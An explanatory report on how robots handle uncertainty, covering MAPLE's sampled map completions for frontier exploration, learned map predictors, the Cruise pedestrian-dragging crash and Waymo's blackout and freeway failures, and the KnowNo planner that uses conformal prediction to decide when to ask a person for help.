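The robot starts with a partial map whose cells are free, occupied or unknown. A completion is a full map that keeps every observed cell and labels each unknown cell free or occupied. For a frontier f and a completion M, the gain g(f, M) is the number of unknown cells that the sensor would reveal from f if M were the real building. Each simulated beam stops at the first occupied cell or at the limit of the sensor's range. MAPLE draws N completions and picks the frontier with the highest score:

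score(f) = [g(f, M₁) + … + g(f, M_N)] / (N · c(f))

Here c(f) is the length of the shortest path to f through observed free space.

Suppose the office robot must choose between two frontiers and has drawn three completions. Frontier A opens onto a large room in two of them but has a wall right behind it in the third. Frontier B leads to the same small room in all three.

| Frontier | Distance | New area in each completion | Average area per metre | Area per metre in the likeliest completion |
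|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 m | 60, 60, 0 m² | 4 m² | 6 m² |
| B | 6 m | 30, 30, 30 m² | 5 m² | 5 m² |

Under MAPLE's rule, the robot chooses B. A robot that trusted the most likely completion would choose A, and if the three completions reflect the true probabilities, it would find a wall there one time in three. At these distances, A is the better choice only if the chance of the large room is above 5/6. If B were 8 m away, its score would drop to 3.75 and the robot should choose A instead.

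### Where MAPLE gets its walls

Aladum and Ahmed start from the Mondrian process, a random procedure that divides a rectangle into smaller ones with straight cuts, so that the result resembles a crude floor plan. For a rectangle of width w and height h, it works as follows:

1. It draws a cost for the next cut from an exponential distribution with rate w + h. Cuts therefore tend to be cheaper in larger rectangles.
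2. If the cost exceeds the remaining budget, it leaves the rectangle whole.
3. Otherwise it picks a side to divide, with probability proportional to the side's length, and cuts at a random point along it. It then repeats the procedure on both pieces with what is left of the budget.

In a 12 m by 8 m rectangle, for instance, the cut divides the longer side 60% of the time.

MAPLE replaces the budget and the random cutting points with rules based on the partial map. It extends observed walls into unknown space, and longer walls extend farther. It often extends parallel walls as a pair. It also extends open floor, because a predicted wall could otherwise close off a corridor that continues. It estimates the usual room size from the widths of observed free space, and stops cutting a piece once both sides are less than twice that size. If a predicted room is sealed off, MAPLE opens a doorway in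 a predicted wall, at a position based on the doorways the robot has already seen.

The method needs no training because its designers wrote the general assumptions by hand, and it takes measurements from the partial map. They assumed that walls are straight and meet at right angles, and that rooms in the same part of a building are similar in size.

### What learned predictors do

Most other methods train a neural network on many floor plans. In *Enhancing Exploration Efficiency using Uncertainty-Aware Information Prediction*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2024) trained theirs on 17,653 partial maps from 2,000 simulated indoor layouts. The network fills in an 8 m square around each frontier. It runs ten times with different parts randomly switched off (dropout), and averaging the ten outputs gives the probability that each cell is occupied. On test maps, about 82% of the cells it marked as occupied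 were occupied, but it found only 55% of all occupied cells.

Kim and colleagues then compared ways of scoring frontiers in four simulated environments, with ten runs of each. All but the nearest-frontier rule weighed the expected information against distance. These are the average times to finish a map across the four environments:

| What the robot looked for | Time |
|---|---|
| The nearest frontier | 212 s |
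| The most unknown cells in view, with no prediction | 178 s |
| The most unknown cells in view, with the prediction treated as fact | 155 s |
| The most expected information gain, using the predicted probabilities | 143 s |
| The most disagreement among the ten predictions | 184 s or 206 s |

The two times in the last row come from different ways of estimating what the sensor would detect. Both are longer than the time without prediction, so sending the robot wherever the network's predictions were least certain was a mistake.

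*MapEx* (Ho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) also uses disagreement, but combines it with an estimate of what the sensor could see. It trains three networks on different parts of a dataset and averages their predictions into one map. A simulated beam crosses this map and stops when the occupancies of the cells on its path add up to at least 0.8. Averaging can distort the estimated view. If the networks place the same thin wall at 2, 4 and 6 m, the averaged map has an occupancy of one-third at each distance, so the beam stops only at 6 m, whereas the average distance across the three separate maps is 4 m.

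MapEx then adds up how much the networks' predictions differ across the cells in view, so a room that all three predict identically adds nothing to the score. This suits Ho and colleagues' goal of understanding a building as well as possible within a time limit, but a robot that has to observe every room must still visit that one.

Trusting a single guess can be worse than not guessing. In *CogniPlan*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) gave an established exploration planner predicted layouts, which it treated as true. Across 150 simulated maps, the robot travelled 3% farther than one that always went to the nearest frontier. They attribute the extra distance to early predictions that kept changing and made the robot zigzag. With their own planner, a trained network that considers four sampled layouts at once, the robot travelled 15% less than the nearest-frontier robot.

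### How much the guesses help

Aladum and Ahmed tested MAPLE in simulation on ten floor plans from the KTH campus in Stockholm and ten maps built from real robots' sensor data. They used four starting points per map and sensor ranges of 5, 10 and 20 m. The simulation always gave the robot its exact position and error-free sensor readings. They compared MAPLE with three other planners by how far the robot travelled before observing 90% of the map.

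MAPLE travelled 4% to 23% less than a nearest-frontier planner called Nearest, and 11% to 25% less than IG-Hector, a 2019 method that scores frontiers on a single learned prediction. The comparison with MapEx was less even:

| MAPLE's travel compared with MapEx | 5 m range | 10 m range | 20 m range |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTH floor plans | 46% less | 18% less | within 1% |
| Maps from real robots | 13% less | 2% more | 5% more |

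These figures imply that, on the KTH plans with a 5 m sensor range, MapEx travelled at least 40% farther than Nearest, which predicts nothing. MapEx's networks did not cause the extra travel, since they had trained on other plans from the same dataset and distinguished occupied cells from free ones better than MAPLE did on those plans. When Aladum and Ahmed scored each network's map separately instead of averaging the maps first, MapEx's travel fell by 48%, making it shorter than Nearest's. Ho and colleagues had designed and tested MapEx with a 20 m sensor range, at which its decisions depend less on unseen space.

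In another test, they removed the rules that tie MAPLE's completions to the observed walls. The predictions became no better than chance at telling occupied cells from free ones, yet the distance travelled hardly changed, which casts doubt on how much the content of the guesses matters. On the KTH plans at 5 m, the full version even travelled 9.5% farther than the version without those rules.

This may be because almost any predicted walls stop the planner from expecting to see as far as its sensor can reach. *PIPE Planner* (2025) gives this overestimate as a reason to predict maps. Aladum and Ahmed did not test a robot that scored area per metre without predicted walls, so it is unclear how much of MAPLE's advantage comes from predicting walls at all. Kim and colleagues did test one, and adding a prediction cut its average time from 178 s to 155 s.

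Ending a run at 90% coverage also favors planners that seek large information gains. In *Information Gain Is Not All You Need*, Ericson, Pedro and Jensfelt (2025) required their simulated robot to observe everything. In a large office, a robot that went to the nearest frontier travelled 1,893 m. One that sought the largest gains travelled 2,330 m because it had to go back for the corners it had skipped, even though it had perfect predictions of the 30 m square around it.

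Ericson and colleagues' own rule sends the robot to frontiers that are close to it but far from everywhere else, and it needed only 1,578 m. If the robot must see the whole building, a prediction is therefore more useful for ordering visits than for finding the biggest room. Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern on KTH plans, where MapEx led until about 80% coverage and then slowed.

### Buildings that do not fit the guess

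Two of the real-robot maps, Intel Lab and FR101, fit MAPLE's assumption of straight walls and right angles poorly. On Intel Lab, MAPLE still travelled 12% to 32% less than Nearest. On FR101, it travelled 8% farther at 5 m and 5% farther at 10 m, but 26% less at 20 m. Two maps with four starting points each are too few to show how MAPLE would do in a round building or a cave, but they do suggest that a badly fitting guess adds a modest amount of driving.

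Ericson and colleagues measured the effect of wrong predictions more directly by scattering obstacles about 1 m across through their office. The clutter blocked the robot's view, which lengthened exploration by about 150 m even without predictions. When the robot's predictions omitted or misplaced the clutter, the increase was about 200 m. The wrong predictions therefore accounted for about 50 m of a trip of roughly 1,800 m under Ericson and colleagues' rule.

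A robot can fail to predict a room behind a closed door, and more driving does not correct the error. Ong and Teo (2026), in *Semantic-Aware Predictive Mapping for Exploration and Navigation*, trained a network on maps in which closed doors looked like walls, and it often left out the rooms behind them. A second network, which also received the doors' locations, predicted open space behind all eight doors in a small test. MAPLE does not receive door locations. All its completions keep the door's cells as occupied, so the office robot would still miss the meeting room.

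### Guessing where it is safe to move

If the office robot guesses wrong about frontier A, it drives 10 m to a wall and some of the way back. It does not crash, because it travels only through cells it has observed to be free.

The drone planner in *WOLF* (Tian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same separation. Its network predicts what the next scan would show after a short movement, and the planner adds promising boundaries in the prediction to its list of places to look. It checks for collisions and decides which places the drone can reach using only the measured map. In a simulated tunnel that the network had not trained on, WOLF observed 98% of the surfaces on average, compared with 60% for the best of three planners without predictions. The planner also flew a real drone through an underground car park.

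Achey, Reed and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Robotic Exploration and Mapping Using Generative Occupancy Map Synthesis*, instead merged predictions into the map that a four-legged Spot robot used for walking. They did this because the robot's laser could not scan the floor around its feet, so at startup the planner found no ground to walk on and the robot did not move. Adding predicted floor to the map let the robot start without help. In one of two test areas, predictions around the robot also cut average exploration time from 106 s to 82 s.

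When Achey and colleagues added predictions at distant frontiers, the robot never finished exploring. The planner could not distinguish predicted space from observed space, so it treated rooms that had only been predicted as already seen. They conclude that planners need to distinguish the two.

Wrongly predicting floor can also be physically dangerous. The laser could not detect a glass railing beside a drop, but the network correctly predicted no floor beyond the edge. If it had predicted floor there, the map would have included a path over the drop.

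The risk grows with speed. Suppose the office robot approaches a corner at 2 m/s and can see only 0.5 m of free floor ahead. All its completions show the corridor continuing, so it doesn't slow down, but a cabinet stands just out of view. Even if the robot brakes at 1 m/s² as soon as the cabinet appears, it hits the cabinet at √(4 − 2 × 1 × 0.5) ≈ 1.7 m/s.

Averaging over completions is reasonable when a robot is choosing where to look, because a few wasted trips are acceptable if the other trips save more time than those waste. When it is choosing where to drive, a single completion with a cabinet in the way may be enough reason to slow down. Even if every completion shows a clear path, that offers limited protection. If a predictor gives the cabinet a 17% chance, 16 independent completions will all leave it out about one time in 20. And if the predictor's assumptions don't allow for cabinets,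 none of its completions will include one.

Some robots use predictions to move faster. *High-Speed Robot Navigation using Predicted Occupancy Maps* (2020) reports that a robotic car drove faster and more reliably when its controller planned through predicted space. *FASTER* (2019) also gains speed by planning through unknown space, but with less risk. Its planner lets a drone's intended path cross unknown space, but always keeps a second path ready that stays within observed free space and ends in a stop. If the unknown space contains an obstacle, the drone switches to the second path, so a wrong guess delays the drone instead of causing a crash.

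## Two robotaxi failures: Cruise moved on a wrong guess, Waymo stopped to ask

The drone planner FASTER always keeps ready a path that ends in a stop. A car cannot rely on stopping in the same way, because it may block an ambulance if it stops in a traffic lane. If it then moves off, it may hit somebody its sensors have missed. Robotaxis in San Francisco have made both errors. In October 2023, a car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath. In December 2025, cars run by Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, held up traffic during a power cut while they waited for staff to confirm what to do.

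Unlike language-model agents, these cars run on software that combines data from cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) with detailed maps and trained networks that predict how people and vehicles will move. They are useful examples because both errors happened in public use and had bad consequences for other people.

### The Cruise crash, second by second

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause of the crash. Cruise (2024) filed a redacted version of Exponent's analysis with California's utilities regulator, along with a law firm's report on how the company had dealt with officials. Philip Koopman, who studies automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the timings from both reports in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024). He advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

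At 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, the Cruise car was waiting at a red light with nobody on board. A human-driven Nissan was waiting in the lane to its left. Times in the table are in seconds from the moment the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

| Time | What happened | Speed of the Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −38.3 s | A lidar detects the pedestrian, and the software labels her correctly and tracks her | Slowing for the red light |
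| −7.9 s | After the light turns green for the cars, she steps into the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, against a "Do Not Walk" signal | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 s | She leaves the Cruise car's lane and enters the Nissan's | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 s | She pauses there because oncoming traffic blocks her way | 15 mph |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −2.0 s | The software starts to lose track of her | 17.6 mph |
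| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 m) ahead of it | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 s | The software sends braking and steering commands | 19.1 mph |
| 0 s | The front bumper hits her, and the software records a side impact | 18.6 mph |
| +0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her | Braking |
| +1.78 s | The car stops | 0 |
| +1.83 s | The car starts to pull over, dragging her | Up to 7.7 mph |
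| +3.8 s | A wheel spins because her body is holding the car back | |
| +5.8 s | A mismatch between the wheels' rotation triggers another stop | |
| +8.8 s | The car comes to rest, about 20 feet (6 m) from where it first stopped | 0 |

Exponent and Koopman disagree about how avoidable the first impact was. Exponent concluded that the car might not have avoided her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision, and that a reasonable human driver probably could not have avoided her either. But Exponent also calculated that a braking command at −0.78 s, the moment she landed in the lane, would have prevented contact, though the software would have had no time to react before issuing it.

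Koopman focuses more on the earlier seconds. The car more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would be out of the way before it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. At 13.5 mph, the car would have needed a little over half the braking distance it needed at 18.4 mph. Slowing down would have taken little time and left the car better able to stop, whatever the pedestrian did next.

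The software also had information about the collision in the next lane before it happened. From about −4.8 s, its predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a crash, but it checked those paths only for conflicts with the Cruise car's own route. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, infers that the software could not represent a crash between two other road users, or its results. It therefore could not predict from any camera data that the pedestrian might be thrown into the Cruise car's lane.

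### What the software got wrong about her position

After the impact, the crucial unseen fact was where the pedestrian was. The car's response to a collision depended on it, in a procedure that Exponent describes roughly as follows:

1. The collision detection system registers contact with the outside of the car.
2. It looks up where the software was tracking the object just before contact, and so estimates whether the impact was to the front, rear, left or right.
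3. It uses the type of object and the place of impact to estimate how severe the collision was.
4. The estimated severity determines the response. For a frontal impact with a pedestrian this would have been an emergency stop. For a side impact it was an "outermost lane stop", in which the car moves to the edge of the road.

The error came at the second step. Just before contact, the lidars detected little of the pedestrian except one raised leg, which was bent out toward the next lane. The system therefore recorded the wrong position for her, placing her beside the car.

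When choosing how to respond to a collision, Cruise's system treated any object that was not a vehicle as a vulnerable road user, so its trouble recognising her as a person did not matter. Koopman counts this cautious assumption, which was correct, among the things that went right. The software made no similarly cautious assumption about where she was. The published analysis is heavily redacted at this point, so it is unclear whether the system calculated the likelihood of a side impact or simply chose one answer.

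A second mistake then led the car to move. It had already stopped in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to take it. But the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the position as a place to stop. With a correct map, the car might have stayed where it was despite the first error.

The car had plenty of evidence that she was underneath it:

- The software had tracked her for more than half a minute and lost her within a few feet of the car.
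- The front wheel triggered the anti-lock brakes as it ran over her.
- A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs from the collision to the final stop. The software detected the legs briefly but never labelled or tracked them.
- During the pullover, a wheel spun because her body was resisting the car's movement.

The car eventually stopped, but only because the software treated the mismatch between the wheels as a sign of mechanical trouble. Otherwise, it could have continued the manoeuvre for up to 100 feet. The software did not conclude from any of the signals that someone was trapped, though together they would have made this very likely.

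Koopman says the software in essence forgot the pedestrian. An occupancy grid marks cells the sensors cannot observe as unknown, but software that loses track of a person can keep no record that anyone is missing. He suggests that designers account for people the software has stopped tracking, and that a car not move after a crash until the position of everyone nearby is clear, including anyone who might be under it.

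### What staying still would have cost

The car sent a request for help to Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona, but began to move 0.05 s after it had stopped, without waiting for an answer. According to Koopman's timeline, the remote staff were connected within 5 s of the impact, or about 3 s after the first stop. By then the car was pulling over. Interview notes record that the staff had seen the pedestrian flung onto the hood and could "see and hear the bumps".

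Waiting would have blocked one of two lanes at night, with no passenger to delay. Moving did not clear the street and gained almost nothing, since the car was already in the outermost lane. Emergency crews arrived within eight minutes and asked the remote staff to keep the car where it was while they freed her.

Rough numbers are enough for this comparison. Suppose that dragging a trapped person is as bad as blocking a lane for 100,000 minutes. A one-minute wait is then worthwhile if the chance that someone is under the car exceeds 1 in 100,000. The software had just recorded a collision with a presumed person and had no location for that person, so any reasonable estimate of that chance would have been far higher.

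Waiting for a person does not guarantee the right decision, however. Cruise first classified the crash as minor because its remote staff had described it as a "minor collision". An operator with that impression might have told the car to pull over, even though the video and sound gave good reasons not to. Exponent wrote that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

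The only reason the reports give for Cruise's immediate pullover is that the company wanted the car to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman suggests that Cruise may also have been responding to public criticism. San Francisco's emergency services had made dozens of complaints about robotaxis that blocked roads or disrupted their work, and clearing the lane quickly would avoid more of them. He argues that pulling over does not always minimise risk, especially after a crash, when people may be lying on the road and sensors may be damaged.

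California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and Cruise recalled 950 vehicles on 2 November. The suspension also concerned the company's failure to tell officials plainly about the dragging, so it can't be attributed to the driving error alone.

### Waymo's cars in the blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco and left traffic signals dark across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, explains that the company's cars are supposed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where each driver stops and then takes a turn. Sometimes a car asks remote staff to confirm its choice before it proceeds.

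The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many sent confirmation requests at about the same time that a backlog formed, and the slow replies sometimes added to the congestion. As the outage went on, Waymo suspended its service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

Unlike the Cruise car, these cars waited for an answer. The immediate result was blocked streets rather than an injury, though blocked streets can be dangerous too. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who works on automated driving, noted that the cars appeared to have stopped in intersections and active traffic lanes. His *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* considered several explanations before Waymo released its own. The power cut might have disrupted wireless communication, so that no help could reach the cars. Staff might instead have answered with suggestions that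 the cars' software did not accept. The third explanation was that the industry has poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are more than staff can handle. Waymo's account of a backlog fits this third explanation best, though it leaves out how the company ordered its queue.

### Why asking costs more when every car asks

KnowNo and similar methods, discussed later in this report, usually treat a question as an interruption with a fixed penalty. That works for one robot with one helper, but when many cars share a team, the penalty depends on how many other cars are asking at the same time.

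The figures in this example are invented. A company has 500 cars and ten remote staff. Each request takes one staff member 30 seconds to answer, so the team can handle 20 a minute. A car that makes a request stands still until it gets an answer, then drives until something prompts another request.

| Driving time between requests | Requests per minute if nobody waited | Delay per request | Cars standing still |
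|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 8 | About 30 s | 4 |
| 30 minutes | 17 | Under 1 minute | About 10 |
| 15 minutes | 33 | 10 minutes | 200 |
| 5 minutes | 100 | 20 minutes | 400 |

The team can answer 20 requests a minute, so doubling the requests from 8 to 17 a minute makes little difference. At 33 a minute, the team has no spare time. Each of the 500 cars then gets an answer every 25 minutes on average, driving for 15 of those minutes and waiting for the other 10.

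An unnecessary question also delays other cars more as the queue grows. Each question uses 3 s of the team's capacity, so if 200 cars are waiting behind it, it adds 10 minutes to their combined delay. A car that compares the value of information only with its own expected wait ignores that delay and will ask too often.

The example probably understates the problem on real streets. A car waiting in a traffic lane blocks other cars, and the jam may prompt more requests. Extra staff would help, but a company that hires for an average day will have too few when one event affects the whole fleet. Smith also noticed from pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have to free particular cars first. He doubts that a system that treats each car as independent can do this easily.

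Waymo's main change was to reduce the number of confirmation requests its cars send. It said it had adopted the requests out of caution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. It said it would now send its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and expand its training for first responders, more than 25,000 of whom it had already trained.

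Information about an outage could eliminate many requests without making the cars drive less cautiously. Suppose that on an ordinary day one traffic signal in 10,000 is dark, and that the software mistakes one lit signal in 10,000 for a dark one. When a signal looks dark, there is only about a 50% chance that it is, so asking makes sense. If the software has data showing that a third of the city's signals are out, the chance rises above 99.9%. These numbers are also invented, and Waymo has not explained how its cars use outage information. Such information would help less with other uncertainties, such as whether another driver was about to give way.

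The four-way-stop rule could even mislead a car if a police officer was standing in the intersection. According to Waymo, congestion forced the police to direct traffic by hand. An officer's signals replace the rule, so a car that confidently applied it would be wrong.

### Choosing where to wait

The Cruise car should have stayed where it was, because any movement could hurt someone it could not see. A Waymo car stopped in the middle of an intersection may need to move, because it can block a fire engine. A rule such as "when unsure, stop" does not distinguish between these cases.

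A car can handle both short and long waits for a reply more easily if it asks before it has to stop. A car approaching a dark signal at 25 mph covers the last 100 m in about 9 s. If replies usually take 5 s, it can ask from that distance and have an answer before it arrives. If the queue is ten minutes long, it needs a place to wait and should look for one before it reaches the intersection. It helps for the car to know how long replies are taking before it stops, because it has fewer options afterward.

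Smith wants the industry's standards to set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition. SAE J3016, the usual classification of automated driving, reserves level 4 for systems that can handle their own failures without a human driver. Smith argues that a car that simply pauses in an active lane to wait for remote help, in a way a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3. On this view, a company has to show that its cars can wait safely as well as request help.

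In a letter, Senator Markey (2026) asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, to investigate remote assistance. The senator's own inquiry had found that companies' policies and their requirements for remote staff varied widely.

### The failures that followed in 2026

In 2026, regulators turned to cases in which Waymo's cars kept going. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed in May, concerned flooded roads. On faster roads, a car that detected water that might be too deep to cross could slow down but not stop. The failure was in how the software responded to the possible hazard it had detected.

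In June Waymo recalled 3,871 of its fifth-generation driving systems because the software could let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed (NHTSA, 2026). According to the recall notice, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, some cars failed to recognise the construction zone and others were "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". A better view of the cones would help with the first problem but not the second, in which the car gives the closure too little weight.

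The following month NHTSA publicly warned the whole industry. Its *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* describes a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders. Some had driven into active emergency scenes, some had blocked ambulances and firefighters, and others had failed to respond to flares, smoke or traffic cones. The agency told developers to concentrate on the problem immediately and arranged meetings to hear their solutions.

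In the letter, NHTSA called the inability to handle such scenes a "functional insufficiency", according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). In safety engineering, the term means that a system falls short even though nothing in it is broken. Koopman also applies it to the Cruise crash, for which Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed.

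Waymo began updating its software on 16 June to detect and avoid closed construction zones, according to the recall summary *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). But on 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

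The officers were carrying out a traffic break, in which patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind them. They may be protecting a crash scene or workers farther ahead that drivers cannot yet see. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls encountering a traffic break for the first time without knowing what it was, and slowing down and staying behind the police. Drivers can do this without knowing what is happening ahead, and it causes only a short delay. The Waymo car instead drove briefly onto the shoulder to get past.

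California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department acted because the cars had repeatedly entered construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. The restriction applies to Waymo's permits for public service and driverless testing (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026). Waymo then paused freeway driving in all five areas where it had offered it, which *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists as the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

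*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes two more recalls that Waymo issued on 20 November, each apparently covering its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, with eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, or about two a week. Waymo has responded by keeping the cars off freeways for now. The other concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed them by hand. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a permanent fix for one of the two problems.

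These incidents show that one company's cars can ask too often in one situation and go ahead too readily in another. Making the whole system more or less cautious would reduce one error and increase the other. The incidents do not show that Waymo's changes after the blackout made its cars too bold, because construction zones and traffic breaks are different from dark signals, and no published evidence connects the incidents to the update about power cuts.

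### Waymo's defence and its critics

Waymo blames most of the gridlock during the blackout on the size of the outage and the number of dark signals. City officials had advised residents to stay at home, and the company says its cars still crossed thousands of intersections. It also cites more than 100 million driverless miles and a record of improving road safety. Rivers reports that Waymo claims its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the freeway incidents.

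A low crash rate is strong evidence about crashes, but it does not measure the harm done by a stationary car. A robotaxi that delays an ambulance by four minutes may leave the patient worse off without hitting anything. Smith also considers the conditions in the blackout unusual but foreseeable, and says that city first responders are in effect subsidising the development of driverless cars. He and another scholar, Matt Wansley, had already called for emergency plans that account for lost communications and overwhelmed remote staff. California objected to the freeway incidents because they kept recurring, and the absence of injuries does not address that objection.

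Smith also asked Waymo to say more about what goes wrong, including what it does not yet know, and to report when it has made the changes it promises. Waymo's account of the blackout gives the number of dark signals its cars crossed, but not how many requests they sent, how long the replies took, or how many cars were standing in traffic lanes in the meantime.

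## KnowNo: a language-model planner that asks a person when unsure

KnowNo, a planner for robots that take instructions in ordinary language, uses a measured error rate to decide when to ask a person for help. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces it with the example of a person who tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The robot should ask which bowl the person means rather than guess, because the metal one might damage the microwave or start a fire.

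Some newer planners still use KnowNo's rule but ask fewer questions. Several papers from 2026 replace the rule with a calculation of the burden of asking a question and what the answer would change.

### From an instruction to a question

KnowNo uses a language model to propose actions and a fixed cut-off to decide whether to ask:

1. The model receives a text description of the scene, the instruction and a few worked examples. It proposes four different next actions, labelled A to D, and the software adds option E, "an option not listed here".
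2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. Its probabilities for the five letters become the confidence scores.
3. The software discards every option with a score below the cut-off.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose among the remaining options. The person stops the robot if the right one is missing.

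A language model produces text in small pieces, and the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its pieces. A long description of an action therefore tends to score lower than an equally sensible short one. Scoring the letters instead avoids this problem because each letter is a single piece.

### Setting the cut-off

A language model's confidence scores may be badly calibrated. KnowNo handles this with conformal prediction, which sets the cut-off from past cases:

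1. People collect N situations like those the robot will face and label the right action in each.
2. The model scores the options. The error score for each situation is 1 minus the model's confidence in the right action.
3. The designer chooses an error allowance ε. The threshold q is the k-th smallest error score, where k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.
4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q.

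With 19 calibration cases and a 10% error allowance, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest error score. If that score is 0.75, the robot keeps options with a confidence of at least 0.25. Suppose the model gives the plastic bowl 0.62, the metal bowl 0.30 and a third option 0.08. Both bowls remain, so the robot asks. If the confidences were 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, only one option would remain and the robot would act.

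The 10% follows from a counting argument. If the new situation comes from the same mix as the 19 old ones, its error score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The robot discards the right option only if the new score is higher than the 18th smallest old one, which puts it in 19th or 20th place, a 2 in 20 chance. This holds however good the model is, but with a worse model more options stay above the cut-off, so the robot asks more questions.

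### What the guarantee covers

KnowNo guarantees that, across new situations drawn from the same mix as the calibration set, the remaining options include the right one at least 90% of the time. This is an average, so the rate can be lower for some kinds of instruction. For example, if 80% of instructions are clear and the robot always keeps the right option for them, it can discard the right option for half of the ambiguous ones and still average 90%.

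The figure is also an average over possible calibration sets, so the true rate for any one set can be lower, especially if the set is small. With 19 cases, about one set in a hundred would give a true rate below 70%. With 400 cases, the number Ren and colleagues used, about one set in a hundred would give a true rate below about 86%. To allow for this, they make the cut-off slightly stricter, so that the chosen rate holds with 99% probability for the calibration set they have.

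Tasks with several steps need another correction. If the robot kept the right option 90% of the time at each of five independent steps, it would keep it at all five only 59% of the time. KnowNo therefore calibrates on whole tasks and gives each task the error score of its worst step, so the allowed error rate applies to the whole task.

The robot completes the task at the guaranteed rate only if the text also describes the relevant objects correctly, the person answers correctly, and the robot can carry out the chosen action. KnowNo checks none of these conditions. If the description omits a cup behind the toaster, the model may give a high score to the only cup the description mentions, and the robot will act without asking.

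### Success and help rates

Ren and colleagues first tested KnowNo on a simulated robot arm that moved blocks and bowls. The instructions were vague about which object to move, how many to move or where to put them. The researchers compared six methods at a target of 85% success, with 200 trials per method for each type of vagueness, and KnowNo came closest to the target overall. One alternative, Simple Set, added options in order of confidence until their total confidence passed a set level. At some success rates, KnowNo needed 24% less help than Simple Set.

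They then used two real robots, with Google's PaLM 2-L as the language model. One sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, which the prompt only partly described. The other picked up and threw away objects in an office kitchen. The researchers tuned Simple Set to match KnowNo's planning success in simulation, so the two methods differed mainly in the amount of help they used.

| Test | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
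|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food sorting | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Food sorting | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Food sorting | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0 |
| Office kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Office kitchen | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Office kitchen | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0 |

Asking helped a great deal, but KnowNo asked often. In food sorting, it asked at least once in 92% of trials. Many of the instructions were deliberately ambiguous, so a robot in an ordinary home might ask less often.

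The kitchen test also shows the limits of the guarantee. KnowNo chose the right plan 87% of the time, above the 85% target, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. When Ren and colleagues replaced PaLM 2-L with GPT-3.5, which favoured the options labelled D and E, planning success stayed at 87% but the help rate rose from 67% to 86%.

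### Later planners that keep the rule

A planner can ask for help less often if it rules out actions the robot cannot perform. *LBAP* (2024) describes a planner that multiplies each confidence score by an estimate of whether the robot can perform the action. It checks that the objects named in the action are present, and asks the model whether the action is possible and safe. In kitchen tasks modelled on KnowNo's, when both planners were correct 70% of the time, this one asked for help 42% of the time and KnowNo 63%. A version that used a vision model's list of objects also helped screen out objects the vision model had invented, which happened in four scenarios.

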